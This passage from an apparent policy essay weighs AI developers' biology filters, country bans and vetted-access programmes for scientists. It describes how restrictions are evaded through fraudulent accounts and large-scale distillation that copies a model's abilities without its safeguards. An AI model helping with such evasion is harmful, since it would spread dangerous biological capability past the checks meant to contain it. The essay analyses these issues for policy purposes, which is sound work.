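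The argument is persuasive for help that could let someone create a new pathogen. It is weaker for everyday biology, where the answer is in a textbook and the user's identity hardly matters. For scientific work in general, the filters may reduce performance only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its filters, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 75.3 percent. The filters would reduce performance far more in virology, but many scientists in other fields could work well without joining a special programme.

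Verification also has trouble with the threat Anthropic describes. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic science or defence work. If scientists don't know what their research is for, their publications and sincere explanations won't reveal it to an AI company. Their institution could vouch for them honestly, or lie. Supporters of country bans can fairly argue that only a broad barrier avoids having to judge anyone's intentions.

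The usual reply is that the bans mostly affect harmless people. The danger from a single weapons programme could outweigh that harm, but this argument applies only to countries where there is good reason to suspect one. It does not explain why a professor in Taiwan needs an institutional contract. It is also a stronger argument for withholding the most powerful biology help than for refusing a chemist in Tehran a chatbot that can fix code.

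The other main reason to keep barriers is to protect the lead of closed models. Covert users can shrink that lead through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba, which used the results to train Qwen. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the copied answers concern biology, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model. Admitting more people could make such campaigns harder to detect among the larger number of accounts.

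Alibaba ran this campaign through thousands of fraudulent accounts despite the ban on China, so a country list alone gives limited protection. Vetting seems to have worked better, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A programme that verified a few thousand biologists and limited how much each could ask would produce little output for training a copy, and would be far less risky than opening ordinary accounts across China.

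Because open models trail by only months, developers would also need to review what they restrict each time a strong one appears.

### Results so far

None of the three US developers appears to have published how many applications its biology programmes received, what share it approved or how use varies by country. Anthropic says only that it has enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme. It has also offered up to 10,000 free or discounted Claude seats to scientists around the world, but researchers who take them still face the biology filters. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, which is the closest thing to a country figure.

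Without such figures, researchers have to guess. A user wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that trusted access seemed to be available only in the United States, or hard for individuals to get. OpenAI's published conditions don't limit access to the United States, but an approval rate for Brazil or Taiwan would show whether foreign applicants get access in practice.

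A programme could approve most of its applicants and still bring back few of the excluded researchers. Suppose a developer's rules exclude 1,000 biologists who now use open-weight models. Under a new programme, 600 of them are eligible to apply, 300 do, and the developer approves 240. Of those, 120 move their main work to the monitored service and the other 120 keep using Qwen. The developer could report an 80 percent approval rate even though 880 of the 1,000 biologists still did most of their work on models it could not monitor.
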